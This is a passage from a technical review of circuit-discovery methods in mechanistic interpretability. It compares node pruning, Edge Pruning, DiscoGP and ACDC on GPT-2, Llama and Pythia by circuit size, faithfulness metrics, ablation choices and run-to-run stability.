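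The search may have stopped too early. This circuit's KL divergence from the full model is 0.0047, about a tenth of that for the greater-than circuit on GPT-2 small and far below the 0.23 and 0.56 of GPT-2 XL's other two circuits. A circuit that copies the model this closely probably has room for more pruning. The published sweep over the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ left out GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't test this. One could retrain the masks at a higher $\lambda$, with everything outside this circuit fixed at 0, and see whether heads drop out of the four layers before performance falls. If they don't, the attention block is the right unit here.

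### Counting edges gives a different ranking

Node pruning finds the smallest circuits when one counts heads, blocks or neurons. It often does not when one counts edges. Haider and colleagues report these shares of edges removed on GPT-2 small:

| Method | IOI | Gendered pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 96.74% | 93.74% | 95.95% |
| EP | 94.77% | 98.88% | 98.75% |
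| DiscoGP | 98.49% | 95.76% | 98.60% |
| Node pruning | 93.73% | 94.69% | 99.21% |
| Node pruning, then edge pruning | 97.1% | 98.8% | not reported |

Node pruning alone ranks last on IOI. On pronouns, it keeps 5.31% of the edges, while EP keeps 1.12%, about a fifth as many. Yet EP's circuit includes all 12 MLP blocks and more heads than the node-pruning circuit.

Node pruning's edge figures are upper limits because they assume that all the remaining components are connected. The layer-by-layer counts allow a rough check. The IOI circuit has 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks, and counting three sets of incoming edges for each head gives 1,964 edges out of 32,491, or 6.0%. The reported figure is 6.3%, and a slightly different convention for the links inside a head would account for the difference.

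The edge count depends only on the number of heads and blocks in each layer, so restoring every pruned neuron inside the kept components would not change it. A method's rank in this table is therefore no evidence about whether circuits made of whole MLP blocks overstate how much of the model matters.

Adding edge pruning moves the node circuits up the ranking, but DiscoGP stays ahead on IOI and EP stays narrowly ahead on pronouns. The combined runs started from slightly different node circuits than those in the main comparison, so small gaps between rows mean little.

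### Counting weights or nodes

Counting weights gives yet another ranking. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), the published version of the DiscoGP paper, Yu, Niu and colleagues call the result of their method a "sheaf", a set of edges and weights that can do the task on its own. Their IOI sheaf contains only 1.79% of GPT-2 small's weights and 2.03% of its edges, but the DiscoGP circuit in Haider and colleagues' comparison leaves every hidden neuron active.

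Two circuits can be nearly the same size when counted in one unit and very different in another. Yu and colleagues ran DiscoGP on a set of factual questions, such as naming the capital of Canada, and kept 2.09% of the edges and 80.8% of the nodes. On IOI they kept 2.03% of the edges but only 17.3% of the nodes, so the factual circuit has nearly five times as many nodes. The unit also changes which of their two simpler baselines on IOI gives the smaller circuit. Masking whole heads and blocks left fewer nodes than masking individual weights did, but about 38 times as many weights.

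In the ICML abstract, Haider and colleagues report circuits with "33.34% more MLPs, and 59.8% more neurons" pruned than prior methods in the least favorable setting. Both numbers are differences in percentage points. On greater-than, node pruning removed 50% of MLP blocks and DiscoGP removed 16.66%. On IOI, node pruning removed 59.9% of output coordinates and DiscoGP removed 0.1%. The IOI comparison leaves out the head channels, where the smallest gap is about 5 points. Both figures in the abstract also compare node pruning with methods that had no masks for neurons, so they measure the difference between two methods. The 1.9-fold overcount on IOI is much closer to what someone would find by pruning inside a circuit's existing MLP blocks.

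## Testing whether the reduced circuit still performs the task

Pruning harder shrinks any circuit, so a count of its neurons means little without a measure of what the remaining neurons can do. How much performance the pruning loses also depends on the measure. On GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues' circuits get about as many prompts right as those from Edge Pruning (EP), but on two of the three tasks their next-token probabilities are much further from the full model's than EP's are.

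### Setting up the test

The test needs prompts that were not used in training. Haider and colleagues tested their final circuits on 1,000 prompts each for IOI and greater-than, and 378 for pronouns. In the first version of the study, the IOI test set had 12,256 prompts, but they came from the same 30 sentence templates as the training prompts. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-discovery methods, has a harder test that uses a private set of IOI prompts whose names and objects do not appear in the public data. Researchers submit their circuits for scoring without seeing these prompts.

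The test should also use the rounded masks, and two extra runs are worth the few seconds they take. With every mask set to 1, the masked model should have a KL divergence of 0 from the full model, and any other value points to a bug. Setting every mask to 0 gives the score of an empty circuit, which is needed to calculate faithfulness.

The full model should also run on the same prompts, because its score is the reference for the circuit's score and shows whether there is a behaviour to explain. GPT-2 small got 92% of Mueller and colleagues' IOI prompts right, but only 6% of their multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. It got none of their addition problems right, so a circuit that reproduced its performance on addition would explain very little.

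### Accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence

Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer, but researchers define "right" differently. Wang and colleagues report 99.3% for GPT-2 small on IOI, counting a prompt as right if the model scores the right name above the wrong one. Mueller and colleagues report 92%, counting a prompt as right only if the model produces the right name when it could have produced any token. The prompts also differ, but the second standard is stricter. Accuracy ignores margins, so a circuit that barely prefers "Mary" counts the same as one that strongly prefers it.

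The logit difference measures the size of the preference for one name over the other, averaged over the prompts. It covers only two of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a circuit can preserve the gap between "Mary" and "John" while giving "the" a higher score than either.

KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens. If it is $d$, the full model gives the tokens it would itself produce about $e^d$ times the probability that the circuit gives them, on a geometric average. A KL divergence of 0.1 means a ratio of about 1.1, and a KL divergence of 1 means a ratio of about 2.7.

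For the greater-than task, researchers measure a difference in probability, and the score depends heavily on how they define it. Hanna and colleagues count every end year, which gives GPT-2 small a score of 0.817. The formula in the first version of Haider and colleagues' study counts only years more than ten away from the start year, which gives the full model 0.371. A circuit that scored 0.39 would be far below the full model by the first definition and slightly above it by the second.

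### Faithfulness and completeness

A raw score is hard to interpret, so many researchers rescale it. Arora and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both use the same form of faithfulness,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that does no better than the empty one scores 0. Arora and colleagues define completeness by running the opposite set of parts,

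$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\overline{C}$ is the model with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. Here the best score is 0.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5. The circuit alone scores 3.2, and the rest of the model without it scores 0.8. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{3.2 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.90, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.10.$$

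The empty circuit's score depends on the altered prompts. If these swap the two names, the empty circuit's logit difference may be as large as the full model's but in favor of the wrong name, giving a score of −3.5. A circuit that scores 3.2 then has a faithfulness of 6.7/7, or 0.96. The same logit difference gives a higher faithfulness only because the baseline is lower, so a faithfulness score should be reported with its baseline.

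"Faithfulness" can also mean the KL divergence itself, where lower is better, as it does in Haider et al. and Makou et al.

Makou and colleagues ran a version of the completeness test that measures accuracy. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of random words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. When they ablated a circuit and left everything else running, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits. For the other six, the model got at most one in 225 answers right.

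Ablating the neurons that pruning kept and restoring the ones it removed tests whether the removed neurons can do the task on their own. This test matters more for a reduced circuit than for a coarse one, because the removed neurons sit in the same blocks as the kept ones and may do similar work. If they can do the task, the reduced circuit is only one sufficient set of neurons, and its size doesn't reliably indicate how many the full model uses. Haider and colleagues' accuracy, logit difference and KL divergence all come from running the circuit alone, so they don't show whether the removed neurons could also do the task.

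### How the pruned circuits score

Haider and colleagues report these scores on GPT-2 small:

| Task | Method | Accuracy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Node pruning | 0.958 | 0.466 |
| IOI | EP | 0.952 | 0.169 |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 0.931 | 6.687 |
| Gendered pronouns | Node pruning | 0.984 | 0.337 |
| Gendered pronouns | EP | 0.988 | 0.070 |
| Greater-than | Node pruning | 0.992 | 0.048 |
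| Greater-than | EP | 0.970 | 0.044 |

Node pruning and EP are about equally accurate. With 1,000 test prompts, an accuracy near 0.95 varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, which is more than the gap on IOI. The gap on pronouns amounts to one or two prompts out of 378. Only the gap on greater-than, 2.2 points in favour of node pruning, is too large to attribute to chance, assuming that both methods were tested on the same 1,000 prompts.

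Node pruning's KL divergence from the full model is 2.8 times EP's on IOI and 4.8 times EP's on pronouns, but the two are nearly equal on greater-than. By the ratio above, the full model on IOI gives its own likely next words about 1.6 times as much probability as the node-pruning circuit does, and about 1.2 times as much as the EP circuit does. Node pruning finds circuits with fewer heads, blocks and neurons than EP does, but on IOI and pronouns they match the model less closely.

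A circuit can be accurate even when its output probabilities are far from the full model's. DiscoGP's IOI circuit gets 93.1% of prompts right, only about two points fewer than EP, but its KL of 6.687 means that its probabilities typically differ from the full model's by a factor of about 800. This could happen in two ways that accuracy can't distinguish. The circuit could give both names a tiny probability and the right one slightly more, or it could put almost all its probability on one name and almost none on the other words to which the full model gives some probability.

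Part of this gap comes from DiscoGP's zero ablation, under which the circuit must itself compute that a name should come next. Under corrupted-input patching, the pruned parts still supply that information. DiscoGP's high KL therefore shows that its circuit is a poor substitute for the model, but it is weak evidence that its search method is poor.

### Circuits with a stronger preference than the model

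The node-pruning circuits have logit differences of 5.01 on IOI and 4.74 on pronouns. These are about 1.6 and 1.8 times the full model's 3.18 and 2.62, which Haider and colleagues report in the first version of the study. The comparison is rough because the two versions used test sets of different sizes, at least for IOI. But Wang and colleagues' figure for the full model on IOI, 3.56, is also well below 5.01.

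The margin term in the loss probably explains much of this. Pruning parts that oppose the right answer would have the same effect, and the IOI circuit lacks one such part, the Negative Name Mover in layer 11.

The first version's circuits, by contrast, matched the full model's logit difference almost exactly, with 3.20 against 3.18 on IOI and 2.615 against 2.620 on pronouns. But their KL divergences, 0.61 and 0.49, were higher than the final circuits', which the logit difference alone would not have shown.

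A short calculation suggests why the two measures can give different results. In an IOI prompt, a logit difference of 3.18 gives the right name 96.0% of the two names' combined probability, and 5.01 gives it 99.3%. This shift alone produces a KL of about 0.04, less than a tenth of the circuit's 0.466. On a typical prompt, then, most of the difference between the circuit and the model must come from the other tokens or from how much probability the two names get in total. Prompts vary, so the overshoot's true share of the KL could be different, but correcting the overshoot would probably not bring the KL down to EP's level.

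In Haider and colleagues' edge-pruning experiment, the IOI circuit with a logit difference of 7.92 was more accurate than the one in the table but had a worse KL (0.644). Removing edges lowered its accuracy, but also lowered the logit difference to 6.45 and the KL to 0.626, both slightly closer to the model. Someone choosing between these circuits by accuracy would pick the one that copies the model least well.

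Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two measures for this reason. Both start from the faithfulness $f(C_k)$ of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's edges, and both combine the results for many sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises when a circuit outperforms the model, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) penalizes a faithfulness of 1.6 as much as one of 0.4. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that CPR suits finding the parts that make a model good at a task, and CMD suits explaining everything the model does on it. Someone checking a coarse circuit wants to know how the model works, so a faithfulness above 1 should count against the reduced circuit.

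*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods that correctly find the parts working against the right answer, because including those parts lowers a circuit's faithfulness. The objection is reasonable for a score that covers every circuit size, since a very small circuit might contain the opposing parts and few of the helpful ones. It is weaker for a single reduced circuit, which has room for both.

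### Comparing sizes at equal fidelity

Because a smaller circuit usually copies the model less well, a fair comparison of two methods' sizes needs circuits of equal fidelity. Haider and colleagues' two versions make a rough comparison possible for IOI, since each includes an EP circuit:

| IOI circuit | Heads kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| EP, final version | 82 | 0.169 |
| EP, first version | 41 | 0.360 |
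| Node pruning, final version | 34 | 0.466 |

When EP halved its number of heads, its KL about doubled. Node pruning keeps only 7 fewer heads than this smaller EP circuit, compared with 48 fewer than the larger one, and node pruning's KL is still higher. Much of the reduction in heads on IOI may therefore come from a looser standard of fidelity. This does not affect the comparison of hidden neurons, because EP keeps all 12 MLP blocks in both versions.

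The greater-than task gives better evidence for pruning neurons. In the first version, node pruning found a circuit with 28 heads and five MLP blocks, keeping 4,570 of the 15,360 hidden neurons in those blocks, or 30%. This circuit still matched the model more closely than EP's, which had 74 heads and every neuron in place (a KL of 0.006 against 0.039). In the final version, the circuit keeps only 18% of the neurons in its blocks, but its KL is eight times as high. A more cautious estimate is therefore that whole MLP blocks overstate the size of this circuit by a factor of 3.4 instead of 5.5.

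Anyone who already has a coarse circuit can make the comparison more directly by scoring it and using the result to set the fidelity that the search over $\lambda$ has to meet. If the circuit has already been pruned, they can restore every neuron in the kept heads and blocks and score it again with the same ablation. If the KL hardly changes, the pruned neurons added little, and the remaining error comes from missing heads and blocks. If the KL falls sharply, the pruned neurons were contributing something that did not show up in the accuracy score.

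Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests each method at ten circuit sizes instead of one, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They found that attribution methods and methods that learn masks did best at locating circuits. But the scores are areas under a curve, so sizes above 10% of the edges account for 90% of the total. All three of Haider and colleagues' GPT-2 small circuits keep less than 7% of the edges, so a method could do well on the benchmark but poorly on circuits this small, or the reverse.

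The benchmark's way of counting neurons has a similar limitation. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, keeping one of the 768 coordinates that a block in GPT-2 small writes to the residual stream counts as keeping 1/768 of each of the block's outgoing edges. Pruning only hidden neurons therefore leaves the measured circuit size unchanged. To find how many hidden neurons a task needs, one would have to plot fidelity against the number of hidden neurons instead.

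### How the ablation changes the score

One circuit can get very different scores depending on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, which originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They changed one choice at a time:

| Choice | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
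|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use values from altered prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every token position instead of sparing the circuit's own positions | Lower |
| Average over more prompts for mean ablation | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues tested it in that form, the median score was well over 100%. They also compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same combination of choices.

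The last row of the table is purely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The averages are equal, so their ratio is 100%. But the circuit recovers 75% on one prompt and 300% on the other, which average to 187.5%. Dividing the averages hides the two errors because they cancel out, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the model has almost no preference.

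Miller and colleagues found errors like these in the real circuit. Its scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, and it did systematically better with the two names in one order than in the other. They recommend measuring the worst case as well as the average. For a reduced circuit, the simplest way to do this is to report scores separately for each sentence template and name order, because it is easy to mistakenly prune neurons that matter for only one template.

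Patching can also go in the other direction, restoring the circuit's normal values in a run on the altered prompt. This test is more lenient than Haider and colleagues' procedure because the restored signal can pass through parts of the model outside the circuit, so a high score is weaker evidence that the circuit can perform the task on its own.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that a compiler built from a known program, so its true circuit is known. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on any two prompts. Corrupted-input patching preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge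 looks essential. When they used patching both to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tested found it perfectly.

Makou and colleagues' experiments show how large the effect can be in a trained model. They had circuits for five versions of the copying task, which used words of different frequency in the training data. They added the edges unique to one version's circuit to the edges that all five circuits shared. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, this raised accuracy by 51 percentage points when the replacement values came from altered prompts, by 43 points when they were averages, and by 0.1 points when they were zeros. Zeroing so many parts at once had already broken the model, and a few more edges could not repair it, so the zero-ablation result does not mean that the added edges do nothing.

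Haider and colleagues ablate whole nodes at every position, using values from altered prompts. These three choices lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit, so a lenient test doesn't explain the accuracy of the pruned circuits. But training optimized the masks for these same conditions, an advantage the hand-found circuit didn't have. A lower score under mean ablation could mean that training fitted the masks too closely to the altered prompts, or only that mean ablation sets a slightly different task.

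### Keeping nodes or keeping edges

There are also two ways to score a circuit found by searching for edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the method selected. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, including edges that the search discarded.

Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges shared by all five versions of the copying task. Accuracy was between 12% and 62%, depending on the model, with only those edges, and between 51% and 99% with every outgoing edge of the same components. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest, where the shared edges alone reached about 12%. These circuits are deliberately incomplete, whereas the complete circuits already score around 90% at the edge level in all but the smallest model, so source-level evaluation could raise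 their accuracy much less.

Testing a circuit at the node level is always more lenient than testing it at the edge level. Haider and colleagues' masks keep or remove a unit's whole output, so every kept unit can send its normal activation to every later one. This is the right test for the claim that these neurons are enough for the task, because that claim is not about edges. But a diagram that draws arrows between a few of the kept heads and blocks needs its own edge-level score.

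It also makes the comparison with EP uneven. EP's KL of 0.169 on IOI comes from a circuit with about 1,700 selected edges, but its reported size of 82 heads and 12 MLP blocks counts every component those edges touch. If those components kept all their connections, as node pruning's do, EP's KL would probably be lower than 0.169, and node pruning would be further behind in fidelity at the reported sizes. Haider and colleagues' extra edge-pruning step allows both methods to be compared at the edge level. After that step, their IOI circuit had 2.9% of the model's edges and a KL of 0.626, while EP's had 5.2% of the edges and a KL of 0.169, so their circuit was smaller but less faithful.

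## Checking that the pruned circuit is not just one of many that work

A pruned circuit that scores well is one set of neurons that can do the task. Other sets may do it equally well, and the full model may use several of them at once. Haider and colleagues train 55,464 masks on at most 200 prompts, so many different sets of neurons could fit the data. If another run would keep different neurons, the circuit is still evidence of how many neurons the task needs, but weak evidence of which ones the model uses.

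### How many circuits can pass the same tests

Redundant neurons are enough to cause this problem. Suppose that 11 neurons in an MLP block all carry the same information. Each adds 1 to the logit difference on the normal prompt and −1 on the altered prompt, so the full model scores 11. If a circuit keeps six of them and the other five take their altered values, the score is 6 − 5 = 1 and the answer is right. With five kept, the score is −1 and the answer is wrong. The smallest working circuit therefore has six neurons, and any six will do, which gives

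$$\binom{11}{6} = 462$$

different circuits. All 462 also pass the opposite test, where the circuit takes altered values and everything else runs normally. The score is then 5 − 6 = −1, so the model fails without the circuit.

A stricter test would distinguish the circuit, which scores 1, from the full model, which scores 11. Matching the full model exactly would take all 11 neurons, but the sparsity penalty favors removing each one. Training will therefore tend to keep somewhere between six and 11 neurons, and small chance differences in training can determine which ones. In the full model, each pruned neuron contributes as much as each of the six in the circuit.

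Real models have this kind of redundancy. In the IOI circuit, for example, Backup Name Movers take over when someone ablates the Name Movers. Makou and colleagues also describe work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every possible explanation of each network. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's output without error, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network. Listing every circuit is impossible for GPT-2 small, so nobody knows how many of its circuits would pass. Makou and colleagues also cite Shi and colleagues (2024) among those who found that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

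### What corrupted-input patching rules out

Haider and colleagues respond to this worry by arguing that corrupted-input patching is adversarial. The pruned parts push the model toward a different answer, so a circuit succeeds only if the parts it keeps can overcome that push. On the greater-than task, for example, a circuit has to answer for the year 1950 while every pruned neuron has the activation it would have if the year were 1901.

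Corrupted-input patching does rule out some circuits. With zero ablation, just one of the 11 neurons would give the right answer, because nothing would oppose it. Corrupted-input patching requires six, which is closer to the number the full model uses.

But patching does not make the circuit unique. In the example, there are 11 smallest working circuits under zero ablation and 462 under patching. Patching gives a more realistic circuit size but leaves us less certain which components belong to the circuit.

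Patching also doesn't guarantee that the model stays in normal states. Each pruned neuron takes a value that it has on some prompt, but the circuit combines values from two prompts. No single prompt makes some neurons respond to 1950 and others to 1901, so later layers can still receive inputs that would never normally occur. Haider and colleagues' final IOI circuit favors the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does, so patching evidently did not limit the search to circuits that behave like the model.

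### Two versions of the same study

Comparing the two versions of Haider and colleagues' study gives a rough test of how much a circuit depends on the training setup. Both versions prune GPT-2 small on the same three tasks, but they use different losses. The final version also trains for 500 epochs on every task, whereas the first trained for 200 on the pronoun and greater-than tasks.

Comparing the first version with the final one requires two corrections. The first version numbers layers from 1, so its layer 12 is layer 11 in the final version. Its summary table also lists 12,300 hidden neurons and 1,329 MLP output coordinates as active on IOI, but these are the numbers that were pruned. According to the layer-by-layer counts, 24,564 hidden neurons and 7,887 output coordinates were kept.

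With those corrections, and with layers counted from 0, the circuits look like this:

| Task | Version | Heads kept | Layers with heads | MLP blocks kept | Hidden neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | First | 21 | 0, 9–11 | All 12 | 24,564 |
| IOI | Final | 34 | 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 11 | 9,735 |
| Pronouns | First | 37 | 0, 4, 9–11 | 0, 7, 11 | 1,333 |
| Pronouns | Final | 32 | 0, 3–11 | 0, 3, 7 | 3,291 |
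| Greater-than | First | 28 | 0, 6–9 | 0, 1, 8–10 | 4,570 |
| Greater-than | Final | 9 | 0, 6–9 | 0, 1, 8–11 | 3,366 |

On IOI, neither circuit is just a more heavily pruned copy of the other. The final circuit has heads in layers 3, 5 and 7, where the first has none, and the first has heads in layer 11 and six MLP blocks that the final circuit lacks. The tables give only the number of heads in each layer, so we can calculate only a range for the overlap. The two IOI circuits share between 10 and 17 heads, out of at least 38 that appear in either circuit. The two pronoun circuits share between 2 and 12, out of at least 57.

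The first IOI circuit is especially odd because it has no heads in layers 1 to 8, and so none of the four S-Inhibition heads. Its logit difference still matched the full model's almost exactly. Only heads move information between tokens, so this circuit must move it with 11 heads in layer 0 and 10 in layers 9 to 11. It therefore seems to reach the answer differently from the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced by hand.

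The results for the greater-than task are much more reassuring. Both versions of the circuit keep heads in the same five layers, along with MLP blocks 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10. The final circuit adds block 11 and has nine heads instead of 28, and its counts are compatible with all nine being among the original 28. This agreement is good evidence that the model does the task in those layers, although the particular neurons could still differ.

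The amount by which whole blocks overstate the circuit's size also changes between versions. Inside the kept blocks, a coarse count overstates the number of hidden neurons on IOI by a factor of 1.5 in the first version and 1.9 in the final one. The factor rises from 3.4 to 5.5 for greater-than and falls from 6.9 to 2.8 for pronouns, so the task with the largest overcount changes from pronouns to greater-than. An overcount measured in one run could therefore be off by a factor of two or so.

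The loss can't be blamed for all of these differences, because the length of training and the strength of the sparsity penalty changed too. The circuits also differ in how closely they copy the model. Even runs of the final version can disagree. Haider and colleagues started their edge-pruning experiment from a pronoun circuit with a logit difference of 3.00, whereas their main pronoun circuit has 4.74. They don't explain the gap, but a different penalty strength could account for it.

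### Repeating the search with new seeds

Haider and colleagues checked how stable their circuits are by pruning Llama 3.2 1B on IOI five times with the same training set-up but a different random seed for the mask parameters. They report highly consistent results, with similar scores and similar pruning in each layer. Their map of attention heads marks heads that all five runs kept and heads that the runs consistently pruned, but has no category for heads that only some runs kept.

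This is good evidence that random variation in the masks has little effect on which heads survive. But it covers only one task and one model, with the same prompts, loss and penalty throughout. The seeds could also agree because the training method favours one of several circuits that work.

The evidence about neurons is weaker than the evidence about heads. Haider and colleagues show how many neurons survive in each layer's MLP block, but not whether the same ones survive in each run. In the example with 11 redundant neurons, every run would keep six, so the count would be stable even if no two runs kept the same six.

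Anyone who compares the neurons themselves has to allow for chance. If two runs each keep $k$ of a block's $n$ neurons at random, they will share

$$\frac{k^2}{n}$$

on average. GPT-2 small's first MLP block keeps 2,120 of 3,072 hidden neurons on IOI, so two random choices of that size would share about 1,463, or 69% of each. Agreement of 70% between two runs would therefore mean almost nothing. In layer 2 of the Llama circuit, which keeps 1,626 of 8,192, the share expected by chance is only 20%, and agreement of 70% would be impressive.

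### Looking at what the kept heads do

Another way to connect a circuit to the model's normal computation is to look at what its parts do. Haider and colleagues measured how much each of the 58 surviving attention heads in the Llama IOI circuit attends to the two names. They also estimated each head's effect on the answer using direct logit attribution, which holds the normalisation step fixed and converts what the head adds to the residual stream directly into token scores.

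They found heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, such as 14.15 and 15.20, and a few that lower it. They conclude that these roles closely match those in the GPT-2 IOI circuit. This makes it less likely that the search found an arbitrary subnetwork, because we wouldn't expect one to contain recognisable name-copying heads.

Haider and colleagues report these measurements only for the surviving heads, so the results don't show how many of the 454 pruned heads would look the same. If many would, the circuit is one selection from a larger group of similar heads. The paper also describes heads 15.6 and 15.13 inconsistently, in one place as attending to the repeated name and in another as attending to the right name and suppressing it. The heads it calls "S-Inhibitors" lower the wrong name's score directly, whereas the S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work by changing where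 the Name Movers attend.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. They tested circuits made of edges between whole heads and blocks, not individual neurons, but the same design would work for neurons.

Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The altered prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, which removes the clue to the target. Makou and colleagues made four versions of the task, each using words from a different frequency range in the training data, and a fifth with a natural mixture. They drew three fresh sets of prompts for each version and ran ACDC on five Pythia models, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

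Circuits found with words of similar frequency shared slightly more edges than circuits found with words of different frequency, which made them look specialised by word frequency. But circuits for the same version also differed from one another. All three runs shared 68% to 73% of the edges in the smallest model and 21% to 27% in the largest. Even so, each circuit's accuracy on the other runs' prompts was 0.99 to 1.02 times its accuracy on its own prompts.

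But ablating any one of these circuits left the model with almost no accuracy, so a circuit can look essential even when it is only one of several that work. This is probably because the circuits share many components, so ablating one also removes parts of the others.

#### Testing whether the differences matter

The transfer test starts from the edges that all five versions share. Makou and colleagues added the edges found only with one version, then measured how much accuracy rose on that version and on the other four. They call the ratio transfer efficiency:

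$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other versions}}{\text{gain on the version's own prompts}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the supposedly special edges help the other versions about as much as their own. In the largest model, these edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own version and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

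In the largest model, the edges that appear in all five versions recover only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Makou and colleagues found that including every edge that appears in at least three versions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four models above 70 million parameters. They left out the smallest model because it does the task poorly. This larger set is a better candidate for the mechanism than the circuit from any single run, because an edge that one search includes by chance is unlikely to appear in most of the others.

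Makou and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not depend on the circuits. They took the model's internal activations at the last token of a prompt with words of one frequency and inserted them into a run on a prompt with words of another frequency. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have found a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue means the model should copy a token from the prompt, and another means it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. After confirming by ablation that the two rules rely on different groups of components in six trained models, they ran their usual search and tests on those models and found differences in both structure and function. This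 is a useful positive control, but the two rules differ much more than rare and common words do, so it is weak evidence that the tests would detect subtle differences.

There may be a small specialised effect. The special edges helped their own version by 1.6 to 2.9 points more than the others, and the gap was statistically significant. Makou and colleagues attribute it to the patching method, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. But the zero-ablation result is weak evidence for the larger models, because they no longer worked. Under mean ablation, the gap in the three largest models was 4.8 to 6.9 points, two to four times as large as under patching, but noisier. Makou and colleagues' conclusion that the mechanism is mostly shared still holds, but their claim that the remaining advantage is an artefact is less well supported.

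### Controls for a reduced circuit

The Pythia results suggest that one run of a circuit search is not enough to show which parts matter. Haider and colleagues timed node pruning on GPT-2 small at about six minutes, so 20 runs would take around two hours. Twenty runs are enough to repeat the search with new seeds, then with changes to the loss, the penalty and the prompts.

It is useful to count how many of the runs with different seeds keep each neuron. Neurons that nearly every run keeps are good candidates for the ones the model depends on, while a large group of neurons that each appear in about half the runs probably contains some that can replace one another. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the edges chosen by most runs raised accuracy by about 5 points over a single run. One should test the circuit of neurons that most runs keep in the same way, because no run has trained that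 circuit.

Changing the penalty $\lambda$ gives a simple consistency check. A circuit found with a higher $\lambda$ should mostly fit inside one found with a lower $\lambda$, since a stronger penalty should only remove more neurons. If the higher-$\lambda$ circuit has many neurons that the other lacks, the search is choosing between neurons that can substitute for each other. The same comparison works for circuits found with and without the margin term in the loss, provided they have similar KL divergences from the model.

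#### Random circuits of the same size

Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a weak test because they drew the random edges from the whole graph without requiring them to connect, so many of the random circuits probably had no complete path from the input to the output.

A pruned circuit needs a harder control, with the same heads and blocks and the same number of neurons in each, but with those neurons chosen at random. If the neurons that pruning kept were no better than random ones, the pruned circuit would have at most a 1 in 101 chance of beating all 100 of 100 such versions. If the random versions do nearly as well, the block has more neurons than the task needs, but the ones that pruning kept have no special role.

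The size of the advantage is also worth reporting. Zhang and colleagues, who rank heads and MLP weight matrices by their gradients, compared their chosen sets with random sets of the same size. Two heads in GPT-2 small, 9.1 and 10.7, raised the logit difference on the greater-than task by 0.32. This was 79.5 standard deviations above the average random pair, mainly because random pairs have almost no effect. A set of nine heads that they classify as useful for every task raised it by 0.99.

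Zhang and colleagues' results also show why circuits should be tested on other tasks. The same two heads changed the IOI logit difference by −0.50, a larger effect than they had on greater-than. The paper says the pair has no significant effect outside numerical comparison, but its table lists the IOI effect as significant. That effect makes sense, because head 10.7 is one of the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. Neither version of Haider and colleagues' greater-than circuit has any heads in layer 10, so the methods give different answers about whether head 10.7 belongs there.

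#### Other prompts

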